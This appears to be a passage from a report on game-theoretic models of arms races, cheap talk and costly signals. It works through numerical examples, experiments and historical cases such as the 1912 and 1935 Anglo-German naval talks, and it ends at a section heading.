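Talk does not prevent an arms race if aggressive governments are supposed to say "hawk" and peaceful ones "dove". A government that said "hawk" would frighten its rival into arming, so aggressive governments would rather say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that if a single cut-off in aggressiveness separates the governments that say "hawk" from those that say "dove", both rivals arm whatever they say.

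They find an equilibrium with two cut-offs instead. Governments with the lowest costs of arming, whom they call very tough, say "dove". So do the normal governments, which have the highest costs. Only the fairly tough governments in between say "hawk". The messages lead to these outcomes:

| | Rival very tough ("dove") | Rival fairly tough ("hawk") | Rival normal ("dove") |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough ("dove")** | both arm | both arm | only the very tough state arms |
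| **Fairly tough ("hawk")** | both arm | neither arms | both arm |
| **Normal ("dove")** | only the very tough state arms | both arm | neither arms |

Oddly, two governments that both say "hawk" end up at peace. Governments that always arm say "dove", so when both say "hawk", each knows that the other would rather not arm if it could be sure its rival wouldn't either. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", each expects the other to arm, so arming is its best reply.

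With the numbers above, the cost cut-offs are about 0.10 and 0.18. About 10.2 per cent of governments are very tough, 8.0 per cent are fairly tough and 81.8 per cent are normal. A government has three strategies worth considering.

If the state says "hawk", it avoids paying for weapons only if its rival says "hawk" too. This happens 8.0 per cent of the time, so its average payoff is −0.92*c*.

It can say "dove" and build anyway. It always loses *c*, and it gains 0.01 whenever it meets a normal government, so its expected payoff is −*c* + 0.008.

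It can also be a sincere dove, which builds if its rival says "hawk" and refrains if its rival says "dove". It pays for weapons 8.0 per cent of the time and loses 1.5 in the 10.2 per cent of cases when it meets a very tough government that said "dove", so its payoff is −0.08*c* − 0.153.

The best choice for each of three governments is in bold.

| Cost of arming | Says "hawk" | Says "dove" and builds | Sincere dove |
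|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (very tough) | −0.046 | **−0.042** | −0.157 |
| 0.14 (fairly tough) | **−0.129** | −0.132 | −0.164 |
| 0.50 (normal) | −0.460 | −0.492 | **−0.193** |

The very tough government hardly minds paying for weapons and mostly wants its rival to be unarmed. The normal government finds weapons so expensive that it would rather risk trusting its rival. The fairly tough government can afford to arm but would rather not, and it would lose too much if it trusted a rival that said "dove" and then armed. When it says "hawk", it makes its rival more likely to arm, but it always knows what its rival will do.

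Three indifference conditions fix the cut-offs, which Baliga and Sjöström call *c*ᴸ and *c*ᴴ. A government at the lower cut-off must do equally well by saying "hawk" and by being a false dove:

[*F*(*c*ᴴ) − *F*(*c*ᴸ)]*c*ᴸ = (1 − *F*(*c*ᴴ))*μ*

The left side is what it saves on weapons by saying "hawk" and meeting another hawk, 8.0 per cent of 0.102, or 0.008. The right side is what it gains by falsely saying "dove" and arming against normal governments, 81.8 per cent of 0.01, which is also 0.008.

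A government at the upper cut-off must do equally well by saying "hawk" and by being a sincere dove:

[1 − 2(*F*(*c*ᴴ) − *F*(*c*ᴸ))]*c*ᴴ = *F*(*c*ᴸ)*d*

The left side is the extra money it would spend on weapons as a hawk, 84 per cent of 0.182, or 0.153. The right side is its risk from trusting doves, 10.2 per cent of 1.5, which is also 0.153.

The third condition concerns what happens after both governments have said "dove". At some cost *c*\*, a government must be indifferent between building and refraining:

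(1 − *F*(*c*ᴴ))(*μ* − *c*\*) − *F*(*c*ᴸ)*c*\* = −*F*(*c*ᴸ)*d*

The solution in the example is 0.175, which lies between the two cut-offs, as it must. Very tough governments therefore build after two dove messages, while normal ones do not.

The overall result depends heavily on *μ*, which in this example is also the share of governments that always arm. The percentages are rounded.

| Share that always arm | Cut-offs | Neither arms | One arms | Both arm |
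|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 and 0.06 | 88% | 8% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.10 and 0.18 | 68% | 17% | 16% |
| 5% | 0.125 and 0.375 | 45% | 16% | 39% |

Without talk, both governments would arm every time in all three rows. Every type does better on average with talk, including the normal governments that false doves sometimes cheat.

### What a rival learns from "dove"

Hearing "dove" makes a rival think the speaker more likely to be very tough, because all very tough and all normal governments say it, while fairly tough governments do not. In the example, a government puts the chance that its rival is very tough at 10.2 per cent before any message and at 11.1 per cent after hearing "dove".

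The message still helps because the governments that dropped out of the pool are the ones whose building would have frightened others into building. After two dove messages, the normal government with the lowest cost, 0.182, loses 0.166 on average by refraining and would lose 0.173 by building, so it refrains. If governments with costs between 0.10 and 0.18 had also been in the pool and building, it would have built too, and so would the government with the next lowest cost.

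The model's messages differ from a declaration of military strength because they are about what a government is likely to do, and there are only two of them. The model includes no totals of tanks or missiles, since neither side has any new weapons to count when it speaks. The nearest real equivalent is a declaration of plans, such as "we will lay down no new battleships next year". A published total could work the same way only if both governments read some totals as "hawk" and others as "dove", and the exact number would then add no information.

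Two governments might not read each other's messages in the same way. A babbling equilibrium always exists, and in this model every government in it arms. Baliga and Sjöström also find a worse equilibrium with the same structure as the good one. When 1 per cent of governments always arm, its cut-offs are about 0.01 and 0.49, nearly half of all governments say "hawk", and both sides refrain from arming only 49 per cent of the time. The theory doesn't predict which of these outcomes two real governments would reach.

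The good equilibrium also depends on a very small incentive. In the example, no fairly tough government gains more than about 0.006 by saying "hawk" instead of "dove", on a scale where being the only unarmed state lowers a government's payoff by 1.5. A real government that publicly announced an aggressive stance could easily lose more than that through protests from its allies or its own parliament. If the fairly tough governments all said "dove" to avoid this, the messages would carry no information, and the contagion would spread as before.

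One of Baliga and Sjöström's side results shows how much better proof would be than talk. If one government's cost of arming were public knowledge, the contagion could not take hold. Their example would then have an equilibrium in which both sides refrained from arming about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when they could only talk. But the proof would have to concern a leader's willingness to arm, which inspectors cannot measure.

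### The objection that everyone wants the rival to disarm

According to Baliga and Sjöström, the mathematician Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that communication is especially difficult in a stag hunt, because each player wants the other to cooperate whatever he intends to do himself. A government wants its rival to refrain from building weapons whether or not it plans to build them itself. It would therefore promise restraint in either case, and its rival could learn nothing from the promise.

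Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, call an action self-signalling if a player who had to take it would want his opponent to make the best response to it. They show that when this condition holds and only one side has private information, there is an equilibrium in which that side tells the truth, given a further condition on its preferred action. Choosing a side of the road satisfies the self-signalling condition, because a driver who has to drive on the left wants oncoming drivers to know it. Arming does not satisfy it, because a government that has to arm wants its rival to respond as if it were not going to arm.

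Baliga and Sjöström accept Aumann's premise, and in their model every government wants its rival to refrain. But governments also want to know what the rival will do, some more than others, and those in the middle care enough to give up some of the chance that the rival will refrain. Aumann's objection therefore rules out a simple exchange of honest promises, but not this more complicated equilibrium. His premise also explains why some governments still lie. In any equilibrium of the model that sometimes avoids an arms race, governments that always arm sometimes do so against an unarmed rival, because admitting their intentions would alert it.

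The requirement that such governments be rare is much harder to get around. With the numbers used above, no pair of cut-offs satisfies the conditions if more than about 5.6 per cent of governments always arm, even though more than nine in ten may still prefer mutual restraint. Other numbers would give a different limit, but Baliga and Sjöström confirm in a later article, *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), that the equilibrium breaks down when *μ* is large. They suggest that a mediator might help in some of these cases but leave the question open.

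If *μ* is larger than every government's cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so everyone arms and talk changes nothing. Baliga and Sjöström note that a large advantage from striking first could have this effect, so their result gives little reassurance when governments are deciding whether to attack rather than whether to arm. Talk also cannot help if the danger comes from false alarms in a warning system, because then the governments are not in doubt about each other's preferences.

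### The naval talks of 1912 and 1935

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the strategies with two attempts to limit naval competition between Britain and Germany. In 1912 Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in warship building, for 1913. Baliga and Sjöström class Britain as a sincere dove, willing to refrain from building if Germany was conciliatory and to build if it wasn't. Germany took a hawkish line, and both countries went on building.

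In the model, both governments do build when one says "dove" and the other says "hawk", but the match is loose in other respects. A government that says "hawk" in the model would refrain if its rival said "hawk" too, and nobody can know whether Germany would have done so. Governments that will arm whatever happens say "dove", which makes most sense if the rival finds out too late to respond. Battleships take years to build, and a rival can watch the work, so a government that falsely said "dove" in 1913 might not have kept its advantage for long.

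In 1935 the British tried again, with an accord that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of their own. British leaders worried that they could not easily assess Hitler's true strength, but decided to risk trusting him. This time Germany was only pretending to be peaceful. In 1940 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, said of the western powers, "They left us alone and let us slip through the risky zone."

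The British were wrong about Hitler, but their gamble may still have been reasonable. In the example, a normal government with a cost of 0.5 does best to refrain as long as the chance of facing a false dove is below about 33 per cent, knowing that it will sometimes be unlucky. The model can't be used to judge whether the British had good reason to put the chance that low in 1935. Goebbels boasted of hiding Germany's goals, not the size of its fleet. The accord contained an exact figure, but the British most needed to know what Hitler wanted the ships for.

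Baliga and Sjöström also discuss cases that ended better. They suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere doves when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963, and that Ronald Reagan's hawkish language did not prevent him from later concluding successful arms control talks. The cases show that governments use tactics like those in the model, but they are weak evidence for the theory because Baliga and Sjöström already knew the outcomes when they sorted the governments into types.

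Talk can also start a conflict. In their 2011 article Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who benefits from aggression by his own country and knows its leader's leanings. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000. The extremist makes a provocative statement only when his leader is undecided and the statement would make him choose aggression. The other country understands this and prepares to fight, which gives the undecided leader a reason to do the same. Even the extremist's silence is alarming, since it may mean that the leader is already so aggressive that he needs no encouragement. Neither side can safely ignore the extremist while it expects the other to react. A government that makes a conciliatory declaration therefore has to contend with whatever its own hardliners are saying.

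### When both sides doubt the same thing

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about cheap talk than Kristopher Ramsay's work on voluntary negotiations, which found a role for it in a different setting. In the 2013 model, two states have no private costs but are unsure whether current technology favours attack, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would put them in a stag hunt. Each state has its own assessment of which it favours, and at least one of the assessments is slightly inaccurate.

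Suppose the stag hunt has the same payoffs as the one at the start, so a state needs to be at least 75 per cent confident of its rival's restraint. Readings above zero favour defence, and the two states' readings can differ by up to one point. A state with a reading below −1 is sure it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it arms. A state with a slightly higher reading also arms, because its rival's reading may be that low. The lowest reading at which restraint could make sense therefore rises to −0.5. It rises to 0 when the state considers that its rival is reasoning in the same way, and by another half point with each further round of reasoning, without limit. Two states with readings of 10 still arm, even though each is certain that defence has the advantage and that the other is certain of it too.

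Acharya and Ramsay then let the states talk. If only one state can speak, both still arm, even if it can choose from any finite number of messages. If both can speak and each has two messages, they prove the same result only when the temptation to arm is strong enough. The payoff here from arming against a restrained rival is 4, and it would have to exceed about 4.57 for the proof to apply. They have no general proof, and they stress that their results do not contradict the 2004 model.

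The models differ because Baliga and Sjöström's governments vary in how much they want to match their rival's actions, which gives some of them a reason to say "hawk". Acharya and Ramsay's states do not vary in this way. Acharya and Ramsay think their model suits the First World War, when the uncertainty was about military technology and the advantages of attacking, but not the Second, when the problem was what Germany wanted. So exchanging peaceful declarations looks more promising when two governments doubt each other's motives than when both are unsure whether a new weapon favours the side that moves first.

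### When a small state prefers doubt

The governments discussed so far worry that their rivals will not believe them, but a weak state may worry about being believed. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) study a great power that may attack a small state. The small state first decides whether to invest in advanced weapons, and the investment may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. A dovish great power never wants to attack, a hawkish one always does, and an opportunistic one wants to attack if the small state is unarmed. There is a small chance that the small state's leader is "crazy", meaning someone who might share the weapons with terrorists.

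If inspections always reveal the truth, opportunists attack whenever the small state is unarmed, so it is certain to invest in weapons as long as they are not too expensive. Without inspections, some opportunists hold back because the state might be armed. This effect, which Baliga and Sjöström call deterrence by doubt, can partly replace real weapons, so the small state may invest less often. If weapons are fairly expensive, every type of great power prefers this ambiguity to full disclosure. If they are so expensive that the small state wouldn't buy them even under inspection, the great power has nothing to gain from ambiguity.

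Inspectors could prove what the small state has, but this need not cause unravelling, because the great power may attack, taking proof of weapons as a sign that the leader is crazy. Armed and unarmed states can then both prefer to stay silent.

The great power can use cheap talk in this model to ask for inspections. After a tough message, the small state invests in arming and allows inspections if it succeeds. After a conciliatory message, it invests less often and reveals nothing. Opportunists in the middle of the range send the tough message because the information would affect their decision. Doves and hawks have already decided, so they send the conciliatory message to discourage the small state from arming. Tough messages therefore give the great power information it can verify, but they always increase the risk that the small state arms.

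Because hawks pose as doves, the conciliatory message works only if hawks are fairly rare. Suppose that a weapons programme is worth its cost to the small state only when the chance of attack is above 40 per cent. If 30 per cent of great powers are doves and 10 per cent are hawks, hawks make up a quarter of the powers that send the message, and it can reassure the small state. If 30 per cent are hawks, they make up half, and the small state arms whatever message it receives.

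In the 2011 article's simpler version, the small state does not know whether the great power is greedy or fearful. Suppose that a greedy power attacks if it puts the chance that the state is armed below 30 per cent, and a fearful one attacks if it puts the chance above 60 per cent. A small state that invests just enough to have a 30 per cent chance of being armed, and then says nothing, is safe from both. An accurate declaration that everybody believed would put it at risk, because a greedy power would attack if it knew the state was unarmed, and a fearful one would attack if it knew the state was armed.

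Baliga and Sjöström's main example is Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and was ambiguous about them both times. In the late 1990s his inner circle suggested that Iraq remove all doubt, but he refused because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. The stated purpose of the 2003 invasion was to disarm Iraq. If fear of those weapons was the real motive, the doubt he hoped would deter a greedy enemy helped provoke an invasion by a fearful one.

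*Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* supports only part of the case for ambiguity. It finds that states gain by keeping each other guessing about their exact military capacity, but that they do so even though it creates a risk of war. On this account, even states with no hostile plans would resist requests for openness, because they benefit from the uncertainty.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, tested hidden arsenals in a laboratory. Pairs of people played 13 rounds in which they earned money and could spend it on "rockets". A player with more rockets could pay to strike, which wiped out the victim's earnings so far and 90 per cent of the value of later ones. If both had the same number, a strike ruined them both. Players struck much less often when they could not see how many rockets the other had. But hiding the arsenals did not significantly reduce the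 number of rockets they bought, and Baliga and Sjöström's case for ambiguity depends on such a reduction. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody could profit from striking, so there were no opportunists to deter. The players also could not send each other messages.

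## Costly signals: what would make a declaration more than words

Costless messages fail in Baliga and Sjöström's model unless aggressive governments are rare, so a peaceful government that faces a more suspicious rival has to do something that an aggressive government would not do. Game theorists call this a costly signal, meaning an act or message that an insincere sender would lose too much by copying.

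### The condition a signal has to meet

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) models an employer who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. An able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. Applicants can get education, which in this model does not make anyone better at the job. An amount *y* costs a less able applicant *y* and an able one *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

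Any applicant who passes for able therefore earns 1 more. If *y*\* is 1.5, a less able applicant would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1 and so does not get the education, while an able one spends only 0.75 and gets it. The employer finds that the educated applicants are the able ones, so it has no reason to change its policy. The same happens at any *y*\* between 1 and 2.

More generally, let *C* be what the signal costs a sender and *G* what the sender gains if the receiver believes it. The signal produces a separating equilibrium, in which the receiver can tell the types apart, if

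*C*(insincere) > *G*(insincere) and *C*(sincere) < *G*(sincere)

In Spence's example everyone gains the same amount, and the signal works because it costs some senders more than others. A signal that costs everyone the same can also work if sincere senders gain more from it. Trager's threats are similar, because only a state that cared a great deal about a dispute would run the risk of making them.

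Reassurance is harder, because a state with aggressive plans often gains more from its rival's trust than a peaceful one does. With the payoffs used at the start, winning that trust raises a peaceful state's payoff by 2 (from 3 to 5 in the stag hunt) and an aggressive state's by 3 (from 3 to 6 in the prisoner's dilemma). If a gesture lowers either state's payoff by 2.5, only the aggressive state will make it, and a rival that understands this should take it as a bad sign. If the gesture lowers the payoff by more than 3, neither state will make it. A gesture that lowers both states' payoffs equally therefore cannot single out the peaceful one.

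To make a declaration credible, a gesture has to hurt an aggressive state more than a defensive one. Suppose a state destroys the equipment its army would need to cross a river under fire. A defensive state loses 1 by doing this and gains 2 from being trusted. An aggressive state would lose 4 and gain only 3, so it would keep the equipment. The rival can therefore trust a state that destroys it.

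### Why expense alone proves nothing

Spence also describes equilibria in which everyone acquires a costly signal and the employer learns nothing about ability from it. Suppose half the applicants are less able. The employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is less able, and that anyone with 0.4 or more could be either type. It therefore pays the first group 1 and the second group the average productivity of all applicants, 1.5. Reaching 0.4 units costs a less able applicant 0.4 and an able one 0.2, and raises the wage of either by 0.5. All applicants therefore get the education, and any one of them who skipped it would be worse off.

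A government that publishes no defence white paper may sometimes attract suspicion. Peaceful and aggressive governments will then both pay officials to write one, so a rival can infer nothing from the fact that a white paper exists, however much it cost to produce.

Making a signal more costly does not necessarily make it more informative. In Spence's first example, an employer that demands 1.9 units of education learns no more than one that demands 1.1, but able applicants bear a higher cost. Even a signal that works perfectly can leave everyone worse off. When the employer demands 1.5 units, able applicants end up with 1.25 after education costs and less able ones with 1, whereas all of them could have had 1.5 if nobody had studied.

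A signal of the right size may also not exist. If education came only in amounts of 1 and 3, able applicants would not find 3 worthwhile, and 1 would be too little to deter the less able. Governments may have a similar problem. A speech requires too little sacrifice to convince a rival, and pulling an army out of a border province may require more than a peaceful government is willing to make.

### Signals and indices

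Spence took the word "signal" from Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). For Jervis, a signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, so a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest government can. An index is evidence that observers believe is tied to what it indicates. A declared total of 40 submarines is a signal, while the number and size of a navy's maintenance docks are an index, since a navy cannot run 40 submarines from two small docks.

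Spence uses the terms a little differently. His indices are traits an applicant cannot change, such as age, and his signals are traits an applicant can change, such as education. But he notes that a trait people could change may still serve as an index if changing it costs far more than they would gain. Lenders can treat owning a house as evidence about a borrower because hardly anyone would buy a house just to get a loan. Similarly, a state could build large docks to make its navy look bigger, but the deception would not be worth the cost.

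Some indices are more reliable than others, and an index can become less reliable. If a state knows which objects its rival's satellites count, it may build decoys, and plywood tanks are much cheaper than docks. A declaration is more credible when its figures imply something that the rival can see and that would be expensive to fake. A total for submarines implies much more evidence of this kind than a total for rifles or trained reservists.

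Jervis was puzzled that governments rely so heavily on signals that could be bluffs. He noted that John F. Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 could have been a bluff, and that Kennedy's measures in the Berlin crisis of 1961 were cheap and hardly improved the American military position. Later work on signalling costs partly explains why governments rely on such signals.

### Paying now, paying later

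*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a threat or commitment costly. He can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie his hands by creating audience costs, the political damage he would suffer at home for not keeping his word. In Fearon's model, leaders who would back down if challenged never send either kind of signal. A half-hearted signal may do harm, since it suggests that the leader lacks the resolve to send a bigger one. Fearon also finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

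Real signals often combine two effects. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a mobilised army costs money whether or not war follows, and also makes the state that mobilised it more likely to win a war. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when the state incurs them and whether they depend on its later conduct. Two more kinds are therefore possible. The examples in the table are for a state that has promised to limit its arms.

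| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **The state pays now** | Sunk cost: it scraps some of its tanks | Reducible cost: it converts a tank factory to make tractors, and recovers the money only if it keeps making them |
| **The state pays later** | Instalment cost: it must pay for a long-term disposal contract that it cannot cancel | Tying-hands cost: its leader will lose votes if he breaks a public promise |

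Quek's main example of instalment costs is a nuclear base that the United States runs in an allied country. He estimates the upkeep of one such base in Europe at about $260 million a year, comparable to the $384 million spent on building special storage for nuclear weapons at existing European airbases. Unlike sunk costs, instalment costs can stop if a government decides not to pay, so it may also need to tie its hands to convince its rival that it will keep paying.

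Reducible costs may explain why cheap-looking gestures sometimes work. When Kennedy announced the blockade, he also evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantanamo, the US base in Cuba. The evacuation did not help the United States win a war, but it reduced the cost of fighting one. Soviet intelligence later reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and this reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he decided to write a letter proposing a settlement. He also had reports of a higher American alert level and of an imminent intervention in Cuba, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report mattered.

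A state that wants to reassure its rival must instead make fighting more costly for itself. Quek mentions this possibility but does not pursue it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) have both applied his four categories to AI.

### How people judged the four kinds of cost

Quek tested his scheme on 1,707 American adults recruited in December 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each read that Country X had threatened war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one of the four kinds of cost, and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z did not withdraw, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

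| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk and tying-hands costs made a threat more credible than no cost did, but low ones did not. For instalment costs, the difference between no cost and a high cost was not statistically significant, perhaps because people discount future payments. Only reducible costs made a threat more credible at both low and high levels, which Quek treats as a distinctive strength.

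The wording of the costless versions may explain much of the apparent advantage of reducible costs. In the story about reducible costs, X had paid 10 and would get it all back if it fought. In the story about tying hands, X would pay 10 only if it didn't fight. If Z refuses to withdraw, X therefore loses 10 by backing down and nothing by fighting in both stories. People gave the two threats almost the same ratings at a cost of 10, and similar ones at a cost of 2. The main difference is at zero cost, where the two threats should have been identical but scored 3.11 and 4.45.

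The experiment also measured only what observers believed about a threat between two unnamed countries. People with something at stake may respond differently. In earlier games that Quek had people play for money, players with more reason to fight were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were no more likely to give way when they saw the signal. Neither study tested a promise of restraint, which a declaration of modest forces usually implies.

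### Would anyone punish a broken pledge?

A public pledge looks like an ideal signal, because a sincere government keeps its word and never has to pay. But a bare total isn't a pledge. A government that truthfully declares 1,000 tanks today has not promised to own 1,000 next year, and if it buys 400 more it breaks no commitment. Audience costs apply to declarations of plans, such as "we will not exceed 1,000 tanks", or to totals that a government has publicly promised to keep. (A government may also pay a price if someone exposes a false figure, which is a separate kind of cost.)

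The pledge distinguishes an aggressive government from a peaceful one only if the aggressive government expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. With the payoffs above, that gain is 3. If angry voters would reduce a leader's payoff by 5, but there is only an even chance that they will care, the expected loss is 2.5, so the aggressive leader makes the pledge as readily as the peaceful one. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit.

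Experiments suggest that some voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues asked Americans about a president who made a threat and backed down, and about one who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Respondents disapproved more of joining a conflict if the president had promised not to. Quek found something similar in another experiment. But in a 2023 publication, Takei and Paolino repeated the test by Levy and colleagues and did not find that people punished the broken promise. The effect may depend on the time and the circumstances.

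The evidence that leaders are punished for broken threats is stronger, at least in surveys. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment, run between the 2016 election and Donald Trump's inauguration, in which Republicans and Democrats punished him equally for threatening another country and backing down.

Historical evidence is less encouraging. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them. This is compatible with the survey evidence, since people may tell a pollster that they disapprove of a broken promise without changing their vote. Voters may also understand that a bluff was worth trying. Audience costs can reassure an adversary only if it knows that the leader would suffer at home for breaking the promise. This may be especially hard to know about an authoritarian government, although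 some research has found audience costs there too.

A government may also lose credibility abroad. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a story in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of each group also read that the build-up could count as breaking an earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. All participants then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments.

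Everyone read about a build-up, so any difference came from the broken commitment. Breaking a commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe its commitments by 18 percentage points. Japan's average rating fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the five-percentage-point fall in the share likely to believe it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

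This is evidence that people punish broken assurances as well as broken threats, even when the assurance was vague and the dispute did not directly involve their own country. But the effect has limited use as a signal. A state that plans to arm will care most about losing the trust of its allies, who can withhold weapons and bases. The Americans in the survey were more forgiving of their own ally than of the rival, and a rival that has already decided to arm may care little about their trust. The broken commitment also had no consistent effect on how willing people were to work with either government. The survey did not test whether the prospect of these losses makes a pledge more believable when a government first makes it.

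### Exposure, paperwork and budgets

Disclosure can be dangerous, but the danger does not make a declaration credible if the rival cannot check it. A state that publishes the true location of every missile it has gives an attacker a list of targets. A state that publishes false locations does not take this risk, and may even benefit if an attacker wastes its bombs on empty fields. Disclosure is therefore more costly for honest states than for liars, which is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires.

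Revealing military information can distinguish a state planning an attack from one that intends only to defend itself, if its rival can verify the information. A state planning a surprise attack then loses more by revealing the locations of its forward units, because the attack depends on surprise. Aggregate declarations hardly have this effect because their totals include no locations, which is also one reason governments are willing to publish them.

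Compiling a declaration also takes more work for an honest state than for one that makes up its numbers, because an honest defence ministry has to count its tanks, reconcile its records and settle what counts as a tank.

Budgets tied to declared totals can make it costly to under-declare. Suppose a ministry declares 1,000 tanks but has 1,400, and each costs $100,000 a year to run. If parliament pays for crews and fuel according to the declared total, the ministry must secretly find $40 million a year to run the other 400. This is a kind of instalment cost that an honest ministry avoids, although it may be small compared with what the hidden tanks are worth.

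A ministry that exaggerates may lose money, because a parliament that believes the army already has 1,400 tanks has less reason to buy more. The armed forces would then have reason to object to the inflated figure. Both effects depend on a legislature or finance ministry that uses the published figures and can refuse to pay. Where a government can fund its army from a secret budget, a false declaration costs it nothing, and a rival should give its figures less weight than the same figures from a state whose parliament scrutinises spending.

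### Destroying weapons

A government can accompany its declaration with an act, such as scrapping equipment. Whether this reassures a rival depends on which equipment it scraps. Suppose an army has 5,000 tanks, of which 1,000 are obsolete and expensive to maintain. Any government might scrap those 1,000 to save money, including one that was planning an invasion and wanted to spend the savings on newer tanks. Scrapping them would therefore not help a rival judge whether the government was planning to invade.

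If the army instead scraps 1,000 of its best tanks stationed near the border, an aggressive government loses much of its ability to attack, while a defensive one may be able to rely on minefields and anti-tank weapons. Scrapping the tanks both reveals the state's incentives and changes them. Slantchev's mobilised army is more likely to win and so has more reason to fight, whereas an army that has given up its best tanks should be less likely to win and have less reason to fight. The effect lasts only until the state replaces the tanks, so if its factories can build 1,000 a year, an aggressive government has only postponed its attack.

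The rival also has to see the destruction. If a government says it melted down 1,000 tanks behind a closed gate, the claim is still just a statement. A government can cut up tanks in the open for satellites to photograph, or invite journalists to watch, without agreeing to formal inspections. Outsiders still can't be sure how many tanks are left.

A peaceful government may still decide against a costly signal, because it does not know how its rival will respond. Suppose scrapping its tanks gives it a payoff of 4 if the rival then shows restraint and 1 if the rival arms anyway, while keeping them gives it 3 if both sides arm. Scrapping them is the better choice only if the government puts the chance of restraint above two in three. Mikhail Gorbachev took a risk of this kind when he announced large unilateral cuts in Soviet forces in 1988. A sincere government that puts the chance below two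 in three will keep its tanks, which gives the rival another reason to doubt its sincerity.

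## The cost of being caught in a false declaration

A government that keeps all its tanks may still report their number truthfully if it fears that its rival will expose a false figure. A state's lying cost is what it loses by making a false declaration. Most of that cost is usually the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught.

### When a lie pays

Suppose that, compared with telling the truth, a state gains *G* from a false declaration if its rival doesn't detect it and loses *L* if its rival does. If the chance of detection is *p*, the state's average gain from lying is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. Telling the truth is better for the state when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

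| Gain and penalty | Chance of detection needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| Penalty ten times the gain | 9% |
| Penalty twice the gain | 33% |
| Penalty equal to the gain | 50% |
| Gain twice the penalty | 67% |
| Gain ten times the penalty | 91% |

The penalty might be sanctions, the collapse of a treaty or a new build-up by the rival, as well as a long-run loss of credibility. A state that loses only the benefit of its lie when caught has an *L* of zero, and will lie unless exposure is certain. The last row of the table might describe a hidden force that could win a war, or the lead some people expect from advanced AI. A rival without inspectors will rarely have a 91 per cent chance of catching a lie.

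Rivals also make false accusations. If an honest state has a chance *q* of suffering the same penalty, honesty is worth less to it, and the threshold rises to (*G* + *qL*)/(*G* + *L*). With *G* equal to *L* and a 30 per cent chance of a false accusation, the rival would have to catch 65 per cent of lies instead of 50.

A rival may also detect a lie that it cannot prove. The CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks*, a note on negotiations over troops in Europe, mentions limits on the ability of American intelligence to detect Warsaw Pact violations "and, more important, prove" them. If a rival detects 60 per cent of lies but can prove only a third of those, a liar has a 20 per cent chance of facing a penalty that depends on convincing allies or the United Nations. Proof matters less if the penalty is the rival's own military build-up.

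### Small lies and large ones

The chance of detection normally rises with the size of the lie. Suppose a state gains 1 unit for every thousand tanks it successfully hides. Its rival never notices a discrepancy of 1,000 tanks or fewer. Above that, the chance of detection rises linearly to 100% at 5,000. The table shows the size of lie with the highest average gain.

| Penalty if caught | Tanks the state hides | Chance of being caught |
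|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 38% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 25% |
| 3 or more | 1,000 | 0% |

Without a penalty, the state hides at most 2,500 tanks, because the rival would be too likely to notice a larger lie and disregard the figure. However heavy the penalty, the state still hides 1,000. A rival that hears "40,000 tanks" can therefore believe that the true number is between 40,000 and 41,000 if the penalty is heavy, and between 40,000 and 42,500 if there is none. The width of this range depends mostly on how good the rival's intelligence is, and a heavier penalty cannot shrink it below the smallest lie the rival can detect.

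### Why honest states exaggerate too

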